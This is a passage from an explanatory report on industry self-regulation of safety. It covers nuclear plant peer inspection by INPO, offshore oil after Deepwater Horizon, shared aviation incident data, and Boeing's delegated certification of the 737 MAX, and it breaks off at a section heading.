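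NEIL, like a boiler insurer, does not cover the neighbours' losses. Federal law separately limits what owners owe the public after a nuclear accident. The missing coverage matters less than it did with boilers, because an accident bad enough to harm the neighbours would almost certainly ruin the plant too.

INPO has no legal power to close a reactor. That power belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator. The two organisations met four times a year to discuss trends, and INPO was supposed to tell the NRC when it found serious problems at a particular plant.

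### Peach Bottom

INPO's reputation for toughness rests largely on what happened at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric Company plant in Pennsylvania. According to the oil spill commission, INPO's inspectors reported employees asleep on the job, the inspectors' concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant, and several executives then lost their jobs because of INPO's criticism.

INPO's own account is less flattering. Its president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter to Philadelphia Electric's directors dated 11 January 1988, which the company forwarded to the NRC (Austin 1988). In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that performance was declining and that managers were unwilling to confront poor work. They returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". He wrote again, sent a smaller team to check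 progress, and met the chief executive and his deputy in private. In October 1986 INPO found some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

The NRC was also pressing the company. It fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 after a series of operator errors, and its chairman met the chief executive that November.

The worst behaviour came to light through six engineers from General Electric, not through the grades or the penalty. Philadelphia Electric hired them late in 1986 to make the control-room crews more professional. They told the company's managers about the operators' conduct, without result, and then went to the NRC. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) reports that the agency confirmed the information early in its own investigation. The NRC ordered the reactors to shut down on 31 March 1987, 27 months after INPO's first warning and 15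 months after INPO gave the plant the lowest grade, a 5. The oil spill commission wrote in 2011 that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but the one this plant received in 1985 did not.

The insurer, NEIL, also has an unimpressive record in the affair. It had required access to INPO's evaluation reports on Philadelphia Electric as a condition of cover, and the company had agreed in November 1984. Pate's chronology includes no action by NEIL in the following years.

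INPO had much more influence once the plant was closed, because Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's permission to restart it. At the company's request, INPO formed a panel of people from other utilities to advise on the recovery. The panel objected that senior managers were blaming the operators and refusing to accept any responsibility. The NRC also rejected the managers' explanation, and its chairman gave the executives "the strongest tongue-lashing" his spokesman had ever heard from him (*The Nation*, Los Angeles Times, 1987). INPO inspected Peach Bottom again that September and gave it another 5.

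In December the company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation. Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to see them, and one INPO manager eventually read them at the company's headquarters. Witnesses described operators playing video games and fighting with rubber bands, and said that everybody in the control room was once asleep. In a letter the next month, Pate called the affair "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that the company had removed operators and plant managers from their jobs but had held nobody at headquarters to account. He asked it to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

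The top managers then took early retirement, according to Taylor and Wolak. The NRC allowed Peach Bottom to restart in April 1989. The shutdown had cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, including its share of a record $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

INPO had correctly traced the trouble to weak management early on. But embarrassment doesn't work on every executive, and Philadelphia Electric's were defensive for three years. They gave way after a government order had stopped the plant from earning money. INPO's criticism then carried weight because the NRC could keep the plant closed. Other utilities still concluded that INPO could help end an executive's career, which must have made its later warnings harder to ignore.

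Pate also advised the company to cut back its planned extra monitors and review groups, because he thought they would weaken the ordinary managers' authority. His concern was reasonable, since a manager who expects someone else to catch mistakes may stop looking for them. But six outsiders had exposed the sleeping operators after the ordinary managers failed to act.

### How much of the improvement INPO caused

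American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent by 2010. Ellis's slides give the industry's progress as "63/92, 7/0, 1/6th", without labels. The figures probably mean that a typical plant went from running 63 per cent of the time to 92 per cent, its automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year to none, and workers' collective radiation dose fell to a sixth of its earlier level. The oil spill commission also reports far fewer automatic shutdowns, and a sixfold fall in a radiation measure since the 1980s. INPO's index of safety and performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004.

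The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence for peer inspection than it looks. In the mid-1980s an NRC commissioner said the agency put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50-50. No American reactor has had one in the forty years since, but if the risk had stayed at that level, there would still have been a one in four chance of avoiding an accident for that long. Shutdowns and radiation doses are more informative because they are recorded often enough to show a trend.

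Every nuclear utility joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members, as researchers did for the chemical industry's code. INPO avoided attracting only the worst firms, but its full membership makes its effect very hard to measure. Several other things changed over the same period:

- The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, including those on operator training, control-room design and emergency planning.
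- The utilities' joint research institute developed common safety guidelines and better ways to detect ageing equipment.
- Plants passed to fewer and more experienced companies. There were 45 operators in 1995 and 25 by about 2012.
- State regulators began to reward reliable plants. From 1988 California fixed the price of power from the Diablo Canyon plant well above its running costs, so every additional hour of operation was profitable.
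- Many plants later sold their power in competitive wholesale markets, where an unplanned shutdown could be very expensive.

Taylor and Wolak think INPO was a major factor, but they don't try to separate its effect from those of other factors. They cite a 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, which found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell faster after Three Mile Island, and fell most at the plants that had been least reliable. We would expect this if INPO was pressing the least reliable plants to improve. But the NRC was watching the same plants, and plants with an unusually bad record tend to improve anyway, because such a record is partly bad luck. Wholesale markets probably cannot explain the whole improvement, because most of them opened after the study appeared.

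Competition can also work against safety. Taylor and Wolak give a nuclear plant's running costs as about $15 per megawatt-hour and ordinary wholesale prices as $50 to $60. In the summer of 2011, prices in Texas reached $3,000. A 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn about $40,000 an hour above its running costs at an ordinary price of $55, and almost $3 million an hour at the Texas peak. Unlike the utilities of 1979, an owner who suspects a fault on such a day has a strong reason to postpone the repair.

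### Secret reports and the hole at Davis-Besse

The fullest favourable account of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Rees. He describes INPO as a form of "communitarian" regulation, in which nuclear companies came to share a view of what a responsible operator does and held one another to it. He considers INPO a surprising success.

Rees also explains why the reports became secret. INPO at first sent each one to the whole industry to shame poor performers. Chief executives worried about damaging reports spreading, so INPO's staff wrote them in careful, diplomatic language. INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner, and Ellis believes this made the discussions franker. The executives' worry was reasonable, since within a month of Pate's letter about Peach Bottom, people who wanted a public hearing on the plant were quoting the letter to the NRC.

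Because the grades are secret, neighbours, journalists and researchers cannot check whether they are right. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group that has long criticised nuclear safety, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and has asked how it can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

Other critics argue that the NRC relied too heavily on the industry. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a mid-1990s watchdog report, found 76 high-priority safety improvements still missing from at least 62 plants. Since 1984 the agency had closed more than half of its high-priority safety issues without requiring any change. That figure alone does not prove neglect, because some of the issues may have turned out to be minor once engineers studied them. POGO also cites a finding by Congress's auditors that plant owners discovered all 16 of the significant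 events the NRC reported for 1993 before the NRC's inspectors did. The finding shows how much the regulator depended on owners' honesty, though owners are always on site and would be expected to find most problems first.

Both halves of the system failed at Davis-Besse, the plant whose valve had stuck in 1977. The reactor's cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Water seeped through cracks in the top of the reactor vessel and evaporated, and the acid it left behind ate into the steel. On 5 March 2002 workers doing repairs found a hole about four inches by five, and six inches deep, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the cooling water.

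In *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2017) gives the remaining thickness as a quarter of an inch and argues that a break could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island. He blames managers who repeatedly blocked cleaning and inspection because of cost and pressure to restart the reactor. NRC investigators found that signs of corrosion had existed since at least 1998.

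The NRC had considered Davis-Besse one of the safest plants in the region and had moved inspectors elsewhere. It had also planned to order the plant to shut down for an inspection, but dropped the order. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service condemned that decision as a missed opportunity in *Davis-Besse* (2003). After the discovery, the plant stayed closed for two years, and the NRC imposed a record fine of $5.45 million.

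If INPO kept to its usual schedule, its teams inspected the plant about twice between 1998 and 2002. Its grades from those years are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the inspectors missed the danger or noticed it and failed to get it corrected. In November 2002 somebody leaked to the *New York Times* a candid report that INPO had written after the hole formed. In it, INPO blamed the damage on managers who had put production ahead of safety, and warned utilities that the problem might be wider, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002).

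Davis-Besse was one of several failures. In 1996 all three reactors at Millstone, in Connecticut, shut down to deal with a large backlog of safety problems. Workers there had feared that managers would punish them for speaking up, and the NRC had knowingly tolerated unsafe refuelling practices. Lochbaum lists similar trouble at seven other sites between 1997 and 2016. He writes that in each case the owner acted only after the NRC stepped in, even though the owner had more information than the agency.

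Rees published his book before the Millstone and Davis-Besse cases. These cases don't overturn his account, since a few plants can be bad even if the rest have improved greatly. But both show that friendly inspectors and a trusting regulator can make the same mistake, and that neither is then likely to correct the other.

### Offshore oil before and after Deepwater Horizon

American oil companies had a written standard for safety management long before they were required to follow it. In 1993 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association and lobbyist, recommended that companies analyse the hazards of their offshore operations and manage them systematically, but following this published standard was voluntary. In the early 2000s the federal regulator tried to make a similar system compulsory, and API resisted for years.

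Britain had already moved to a compulsory system after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators there must show the regulator, in a "safety case", that they have identified the main hazards and can control them. From 2004 to 2009 the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, according to *Changing Business as Usual*. Many of the same companies worked in both places, so regulation probably explains much of the difference, although the work itself also varied.

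API also wrote many of the technical standards that the US government turned into regulations. Industry officials told the commission that the standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", a level that nearly every company could already meet. The government had no meaningful rules on how to cement a deepwater well or test the cement.

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig. Eleven people died, and more than four million barrels of oil leaked into the sea. BP was in charge, but Transocean owned the rig and employed most of its crew, and Halliburton had supplied the cement, which had repeatedly failed Halliburton's own laboratory tests. In a survey of Transocean's workers a few weeks before the blowout, 46 per cent said that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe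 situations.

BP had been proud of its safety figures, which showed injuries and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999. Those figures mostly reflected slips, falls and other everyday accidents. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) explains that large accidents mostly have other causes, so a falling injury rate can reassure managers while the risk of an explosion grows. BP had received such a warning in 2005, when an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers.

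Pate and Ellis testified to the presidential commission in August 2010, and the commission then urged the oil industry to create a safety institute like INPO. It wanted chief executives to commit to tough audits, companies to share what they learned, and boards and insurers to see the scores. It also insisted that the institute be separate from API, because the public would not trust a safety body controlled by a lobbying group.

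In October 2010 the government made a safety-management system compulsory offshore, based on API's 1993 practice. The next year the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety, but put it inside API. The center publishes guidance and accredits auditing firms. It has no equivalent of INPO's own inspection teams or of the closed meeting where chief executives hear one another's grades. In 2013 the government strengthened its rule by requiring accredited outside auditors, so companies answer to the regulator for their audits rather than to one another.

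Independent experts doubted that the industry's new enthusiasm would last. In December 2011 a national scientific panel concluded that offshore companies needed a more systematic approach to safety in all their operations (Claims Journal, 2011). The panel also found that the industry had cut back and outsourced its research over twenty years and put drilling technology ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *Safety seemed to be an afterthought before the BP oil spill*, 2011). An API official defended the industry's priorities.

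### Why oil companies did not build another INPO

| | Nuclear power | Offshore oil |
|---|---|---|
| Host of the safety body | INPO, which does not lobby | API, the main lobbyist |
| Operators | 26 utilities at 66 fixed sites | Global giants and small independents, on rigs that move |
| Technology | Much the same everywhere | Varied, changing and often secret |
| Who does the work | Mostly one utility at each plant | An operator and several contractors |
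| Insurance | A mutual insurer that uses INPO's grades | No mutual insurer with a similar hold |

API's roles as a lobbyist and a safety body conflict. A lobbyist tries to keep its members' costs down and needs their agreement, so it tends to favour rules that nearly all of them can accept. But a safety body has to do things that its least safe members will object to.

Peer inspection is harder in offshore oil because companies compete to find and drill the same kinds of deposit, and an engineer on loan from a competitor might learn something valuable. The head of the federal offshore regulator warned the commission about this. A company might more readily accept auditors from a neutral firm, but those auditors would not take lessons back to another operator the way INPO's visitors do.

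The use of contractors makes it harder to tell who is responsible for safety. At Macondo, three companies made mistakes, and none of them saw the full danger. An official inquiry into an earlier blowout, off Australia in 2009, decided not to criticise Halliburton for the failed cement because the well's operator had been in control. A safety institute that grades only operators would miss much of the work, so the commission wanted members to impose the same rules on their contractors.

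The largest oil companies can pay for most accidents themselves, so insurers have little leverage over them. Smaller companies do need insurance, but in 2010 federal law capped an offshore operator's liability for most economic damage from a spill at $75 million, unless the operator had been grossly negligent or had broken a safety rule. The Macondo spill cost tens of billions. Congress considered raising the cap to $10 billion or removing it, but the effort stalled when small companies objected that they couldn't afford the premiums.

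Some of these differences may be less permanent than they look. Before Three Mile Island, nuclear utilities also kept to themselves, and Rees reports that officials remembered each one as an "independent barony". The federal government also had more power over oil companies than over utilities, because it owns the seabed and sets the terms of every lease. The commission pointed out that the government could make membership of a safety institute a condition of drilling there, but the government never did.

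## Shared accident data in aviation

Oil companies resisted compulsory safety rules for years, but American aviation companies asked for them in the 1920s, when few people would pay to fly. Decades later, competing airlines began to tell one another about their mistakes.

### The law that aviation companies wanted

In the early 1920s, no federal law required American pilots to hold a licence or aircraft to pass an inspection. Passengers and investors were wary of careful operators as well as stunt pilots flying worn-out army planes. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Historical Perspective*, the industry's leaders believed that flying could not reach its commercial potential unless the federal government maintained safety standards. They pressed for a law, and President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926.

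*Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926* (Lee, 2012) describes how Hoover, as secretary of commerce, got companies to work out answers to their own problems through trade associations, which would then help the government carry out those answers.

The Act empowered the secretary to license pilots, certify aircraft and enforce traffic rules. Boeing's Model 40A received the second certificate for an aircraft design, according to Boeing's *Cleared for takeoff* (2025). The government also took over the airways, the marked routes that mail planes followed, because airlines were too small and short of money to maintain them, according to EBSCO's *Air Commerce Act Creates a Federal Airways System*. The U.S. Congress' *Air Commerce Act* (1926) required the secretary "to foster air commerce", including by encouraging airports and recommending weather services.

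Stunt pilots could have ignored a voluntary code written by the airlines. The Act applied to reckless operators too, so they could no longer undercut careful ones by skipping inspections. Taxpayers also paid for the airways. The Act is therefore a precedent for companies asking for a regulator rather than doing without one. Some of this history comes from government and Boeing, which both have reason to describe it as harmonious, but Lee, a historian, also gives the industry a large part in shaping the law.

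### Two crews and one chart

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misread a chart and descended too early. According to *Early Warning*, a paper on confidential reporting, they could see the mountain ahead and corrected their mistake. United shared the lesson only within the company. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 misread the same chart while flying in cloud, and the plane crashed. The crash hastened the rule on ground-proximity warnings.

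The FAA responded in April 1975 with a scheme for reporting hazards. But the FAA could also fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots who reported a mistake were telling the agency that might punish them for it. Connell, a director of the system that replaced the scheme, told AOPA, an association of private pilots, that the scheme received no reports in six months. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the information could not go to the FAA itself and suggested NASA, the space agency, instead.

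NASA could not punish pilots, and it already employed researchers who studied human error in the cockpit. In August 1975 the FAA and NASA agreed that the FAA would provide money and immunity while NASA ran the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system opened on 15 April 1976, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*.

### What happens to a report

Suppose a copilot misreads an altitude on a chart and descends 2,000 feet too low. A controller notices, the crew climbs and nobody gets hurt. The copilot describes the mistake on a NASA form, online or by post. Under the rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA can still find that she broke a regulation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

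- She broke the regulation by accident and not on purpose.
- The incident did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacked the competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She sent the report within ten days of the incident, or of the day she should have become aware of it.

The FAA may not use a pilot's report to NASA as evidence against her. It can still act on what it learns elsewhere, for example from the controller, which is why the waiver of penalties is valuable. If she reports a crime or an accident, NASA passes the report on with her name attached.

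A person who reports an incident to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) writes her name and address on a strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her as proof that she filed in time, without keeping a copy. Two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. One of them may phone her with questions, and they may combine her account with other reports of the same incident, such as the captain's or the controller's.

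Even with the name deleted, a rare aircraft at a small airport could identify its pilot, so the analysts decide case by case what else to remove. An edited version may go into a public database, and NASA destroys the original. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took charge.

If the chart looks dangerous, NASA alerts whoever can correct it, in this case the FAA office that publishes it. In 2023 NASA alerted the FAA that two charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern, and the FAA promised a correction. NASA also sends alerts to airports. After one of these, Los Angeles agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that marked pavement closed to aircraft.

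NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System but cannot order anyone to fix the problems it identifies. In its first quarter, the system received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alerts. By the time of their report, Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) had recorded replies to 108 of the alerts and action on 70, a little over half of those issued.

From 2014 to 2023, the system received about 928,000 reports and issued 1,556 alerts, or about one for every 600 reports, compared with one for every 11 at the start. Many obvious hazards are probably gone, and the promise of immunity gives pilots a reason to report even trivial slips. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how dangerous flying is, since it rose from about 400 a month in the early days to more than 8,800 a month in 2023 while crashes became rarer.

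### How airlines chose what to fix

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people, according to a 2007 AeroSafety World article by an FAA analyst who took part in the industry's response. The companies were also worried about the long term. *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*, Bozin's account from the airlines' trade association, reports that accidents had destroyed about 1.4 aircraft per million flights worldwide for ten years. Boeing expected the world's fleet to nearly double by 2016, which at the same accident rate would have meant almost one destroyed airliner a week.

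In January 1997 the trade association, Boeing and the airline pilots' union formed a group to coordinate their safety work. They deliberately began without the government, then joined with the FAA and other agencies in 1998 to form the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. The team adopted a White House commission's goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent within ten years.

It began with the three types of accident that killed the most people: flying into terrain, crashing on approach or landing, and losing control in flight. For flights into terrain, a group of specialists took ten well-documented accident reports from several countries. They wrote out the sequence of events in each, identified every failure, and proposed 106 possible fixes, each with a score for how effective it was likely to be.

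A second group judged which fixes were practical, based on whether each was technically possible, affordable, workable in daily operations and deliverable on time. It also considered whether the public would accept the fix and whether the industry could avoid a lengthy regulatory process. The approach-and-landing study added 192 ideas, and the group reduced the two lists to 13 projects. Each project had a plan listing who would do what, by when and at what cost.

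A permanent group of analysts then compared projects across all types of accident. They weighted past accidents by severity, estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of each accident, and tracked how much of each project airlines had carried out. In a simplified example, one crash kills everyone on board and counts as 1, while another kills a quarter of those on board and counts as 0.25. A new alarm would have had a 60 per cent chance of preventing the first crash and a 20 per cent chance of preventing the second. It would remove (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25) ÷ 1.25, or 52 per cent, of the risk. If half the fleet has the alarm, the analysts credit it with removing 26 per cent of the risk.

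### How much credit the team deserves

By October 2007 the team had completed 40 of its 65 projects, and its analysts estimated that the programme had cut the risk of fatal accidents by 73 per cent. Like the calculation above, this estimate depended on the team's own judgement of how well its projects worked. The FAA later reported that fatality risk had fallen by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, an entry in an aviation-safety encyclopedia, attributes that fall to the team's measures alone. The FAA (2016) more carefully credits the team "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

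The yearly deaths in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* allow a rough check:

| Period | Deaths | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–93 | 123 | 31 |
| 1994–96 | 787 | 262 |
| 1997–99 | 21 | 7 |
| 2000–01 | 623 | 312 |
| 2002–08 | 112 | 16 |

Most of the deaths in 2000–01 came from the September 11 hijackings and one crash in New York two months later. Between 1994–96 and 2002–08, average deaths fell by 94 per cent. But 1994–96 was an unusually bad period, and compared with 1990–93 the fall was only 48 per cent. Deaths had also dropped sharply by 1997, before the team had finished its first study. Some improvement was therefore likely even if nobody had done anything. The team's baseline covered the ten years from 1987 to 1996, so a few unusually bad years distort it less. Traffic was also growing, so the risk per flight fell further than deaths did.

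The effect of the team's work is harder to separate from that of other changes. The law required the improved terrain warning on most airliners, and airlines were replacing old aircraft with safer ones. Nearly the whole US industry took part, so there are no similar airlines outside the scheme to compare it with. The pilots' union, ALPA, claims in *How the U.S. airline industry drastically improved air travel safety* that the gains have "largely been driven internally". Insiders did much of the analysis and changed their own training and procedures, but nobody has shown how much of the 83 per cent improvement would have happened without them.

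The team estimated that the programme cost $540 million over 13 years and saved more than $670 million a year by reducing accidents. The team had chosen fixes partly for their low cost, so the programme's success is weak evidence about whether competitors would cooperate on safety measures that lose money.

### Why competitors shared their data

The airlines all feared a crash on any one of them, because it could make people afraid to fly at all. They also agreed not to compete on safety. Higgins points out in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that airlines do not advertise themselves as safer than their rivals. Knowing a safer way to land is also less commercially sensitive than knowing where to drill for oil.

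The team promised airlines confidentiality, because fear alone would not have persuaded them to hand over embarrassing records, and nobody could pass on sensitive data without the owner's consent. NASA's reporting system gave individual pilots immunity and anonymity, and many airlines set up their own schemes with similar protections. The FAA also adds some pressure. Its inspectors check whether airlines have considered the risks the team identified, and may more closely monitor those that have not, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*.

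Independent accident investigation gave the companies a common set of facts. The 1926 Act had put one department in charge of promoting aviation, regulating it and investigating its crashes. Congress gradually separated these jobs, and since 1975 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has been independent of the FAA and the rest of the transport department. Airlines, manufacturers and unions lend the board specialists, but the board writes and publishes the conclusions. Lawyers cannot use those conclusions as evidence in damages suits. An airline therefore gained little by hiding the causes of a crash, and the safety team could start from reports that no competitor had written.

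These arrangements work best for mistakes that crews and airlines can see. They offer less protection against hidden design faults, such as the one in Boeing's 737 MAX.

### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on board died. The helicopter was following the Potomac River on a charted route that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying over the east bank at the route's maximum of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

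The controller was relying on "visual separation", in which a pilot reports seeing another aircraft and promises to avoid it. The helicopter's instructor twice said he had the jet in sight. The NTSB judged that he probably did not, because the evidence suggested the crew was unaware of the coming collision. The jet's pilots saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony to Congress by the board's chairwoman, lists the records that showed the danger. Some of the counts run a few weeks past the collision:

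| Record | Encounters near the airport |
|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports, 2020–24 | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and planes |
| FAA risk-detection system, 2021–24 | About 390 a month within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically |
| Radar data for two helicopter routes, 2018–25 | 348 within 500 feet |
| Collision alarms in cockpits, 2023–25 | About 15 a month |

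Between June 2022 and May 2025, the FAA's system also produced 874 automatic reports of possible danger in the area. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and a helicopter could legally pass very close to a jet if the helicopter's pilot had accepted visual separation.

The data did not reach everyone who needed it. The Army did not take part in the national data-sharing programme or monitor its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know how often they flew above the route's maximum height. The airline lacked the FAA's measurements of how close aircraft had come to each other. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

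The airport's controllers had identified this stretch of river as dangerous before the accident, so recognizing the risk did not require hindsight, or spotting 85 reports from almost five years among the many thousands that pilots file. After a near-collision there in 2013, the controllers proposed moving or closing the route, and they repeated the advice in later years. They also asked the FAA to mark the danger spots on pilots' charts, but it refused because "hotspot" was a term for hazards on the ground. The FAA also had no evidence that it had carried out the required annual reviews of the route.

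The FAA has a reporting scheme, separate from NASA's, that is meant to let its air traffic staff raise safety concerns without fear of punishment. It received 520 reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023. But some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would not speak to investigators until she had retired. Immunity for mistakes did not protect employees who challenged how their managers ran the airspace.

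The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* blames the FAA for placing the helicopter route too close to the runway approach and for failing to review the route or act on recommendations. It also cites the helicopter crew's failure to avoid the jet, the tower's heavy workload and the Army's failure to warn pilots about altimeter errors. It lists the lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor.

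The FAA both runs and regulates air traffic control, so it had to act on warnings about its own operation. In 2004 it created a separate office to oversee its controllers, but that office was still part of the FAA. The NTSB was independent, but it could only recommend changes. For years it had urged the FAA to require more aircraft to carry equipment that displays the broadcast positions of nearby traffic. In November 2024, in reply to a recommendation about small passenger operators, the FAA decided its existing requirements were adequate.

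Six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed the dangerous section of the route from its charts. The NTSB has since asked the FAA to define a close encounter by objective measurements, promptly notify everyone involved, and publish a database of where close encounters happen. Airlines, the Army and the public could then spot a dangerous cluster even if the FAA's reviewers missed it.

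## Aircraft makers certifying their own designs

Airlines can share data only about aircraft that are already flying. Somebody has to check that a new design is safe before it flies, and in the United States the manufacturer employs many of the people who do this. Under delegated certification, the FAA authorises a company's employees to approve parts of its designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing a total of 346 people.

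### From individual engineers to a company unit

A type certificate confirms that an aircraft's design meets the FAA's safety standards, and a production certificate confirms that the factory can reliably build to that design. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery. The FAA can delegate work on all three certificates. To approve part of a design, an engineer checks test results and calculations against a particular rule, such as the limit on how hard a pilot may have to pull on the controls, and signs a finding that the part complies.

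The FAA has relied on manufacturers' engineers for more than fifty years, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. These engineers know the product better than a visiting inspector could, and regulators in other countries use them too. Under the older system, the FAA appointed the engineers individually. The manufacturer often paid their salaries, but they dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA, and the agency decided whether to renew their appointments. A former Boeing engineer told the *Seattle Times* that "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if the engineers didn't decide as the FAA would.

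In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which took full effect in 2009. The FAA now authorised a company, and an experienced company could choose the engineers itself. Boeing had about 1,500 such engineers. Its managers and advisers handled much of the engineers' contact with the FAA, partly because the agency's experts had been getting too many questions. An international panel of regulators that reviewed the MAX concluded that this arrangement kept the engineers from raising concerns freely.

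The engineers still had a duty to represent the FAA. But Boeing now chose and managed them as well as paying them.

The FAA meant to delegate low-risk, well-understood features and to examine new or critical ones itself. But by 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft. On the MAX, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the design. These counts may exaggerate how much judgement the FAA gave up, since many tasks are routine. But the FAA also delegated the review of safety documents on the software involved in both crashes, which it had at first kept.

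The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, only six of them senior, for five families of aircraft. That was about one FAA engineer for every 60 of Boeing's authorised engineers.

### Larger engines and a software correction

In 2011 Airbus was offering airlines a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing thought it had no time to design a new competitor, so it put larger engines on the 737, a model the FAA had first certified in 1967. The 737's existing engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing had to mount the new ones higher and further forward. When the plane's nose was pointing steeply up, the new engines' housings produced extra lift that tended to push the nose up further.

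Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A vane on the side of the aircraft measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle is too steep, the wing can lose lift, or stall. When the vane showed a steep angle, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

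The aircraft had a vane on each side, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that vane gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down in normal flight. Boeing's redesign after the crashes compares the two vanes' readings and stops MCAS if they disagree.

Boeing had commercial reasons to present the software as a minor addition. The FAA was reviewing the MAX as a version of an existing aircraft, and airlines wanted their 737 pilots to fly it without costly simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the training proved necessary. In notes of a June 2013 meeting, Boeing staff warned that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and one of the engineers authorised to act for the FAA also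 agreed. Boeing later told the House Committee that the meeting had decided to keep the name MCAS, but the same notes show that the name was to be kept only inside the company.

The first version of MCAS activated only in sharp manoeuvres at high speed, when it detected both a strong g-force and a steep angle. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where there is no strong g-force to detect, and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. If the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could start again five seconds later. A single faulty vane could now set off a series of much larger movements.

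### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing expected pilots to recognise the unwanted movement, pull back, and if necessary use two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. Federal guidance assumed that they would respond within four seconds. But in a simulator test in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". At least four of the authorised engineers knew about this test. No rule specifically required them to tell the FAA, and the House Committee found no evidence that any of them did.

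Boeing's estimate of how pilots would react affected the design. FAA rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so if Boeing had rated a false MCAS activation as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one vane. It gave the failure a less severe rating because it assumed pilots would cope, though most of them did not know MCAS existed. The NTSB later found that Boeing's simulator tests had omitted the other warnings that a faulty vane sets off, including a shaking control column and alerts about speed and altitude.

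Engineers at Boeing noticed the weaknesses. In 2015 an authorised engineer asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle-of-attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with MCAS activating repeatedly, an authorised engineer asked whether airline pilots could counter the activations. Boeing decided that there was "No real requirement violation" and made small adjustments. The engineer did not raise the matter with the FAA.

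The MAX therefore supports one argument for insiders, that they see hazards first. But the engineers who saw these hazards worked for a company that would have to pay for a redesign, and they had no clear duty to tell anyone else.

### What the FAA knew

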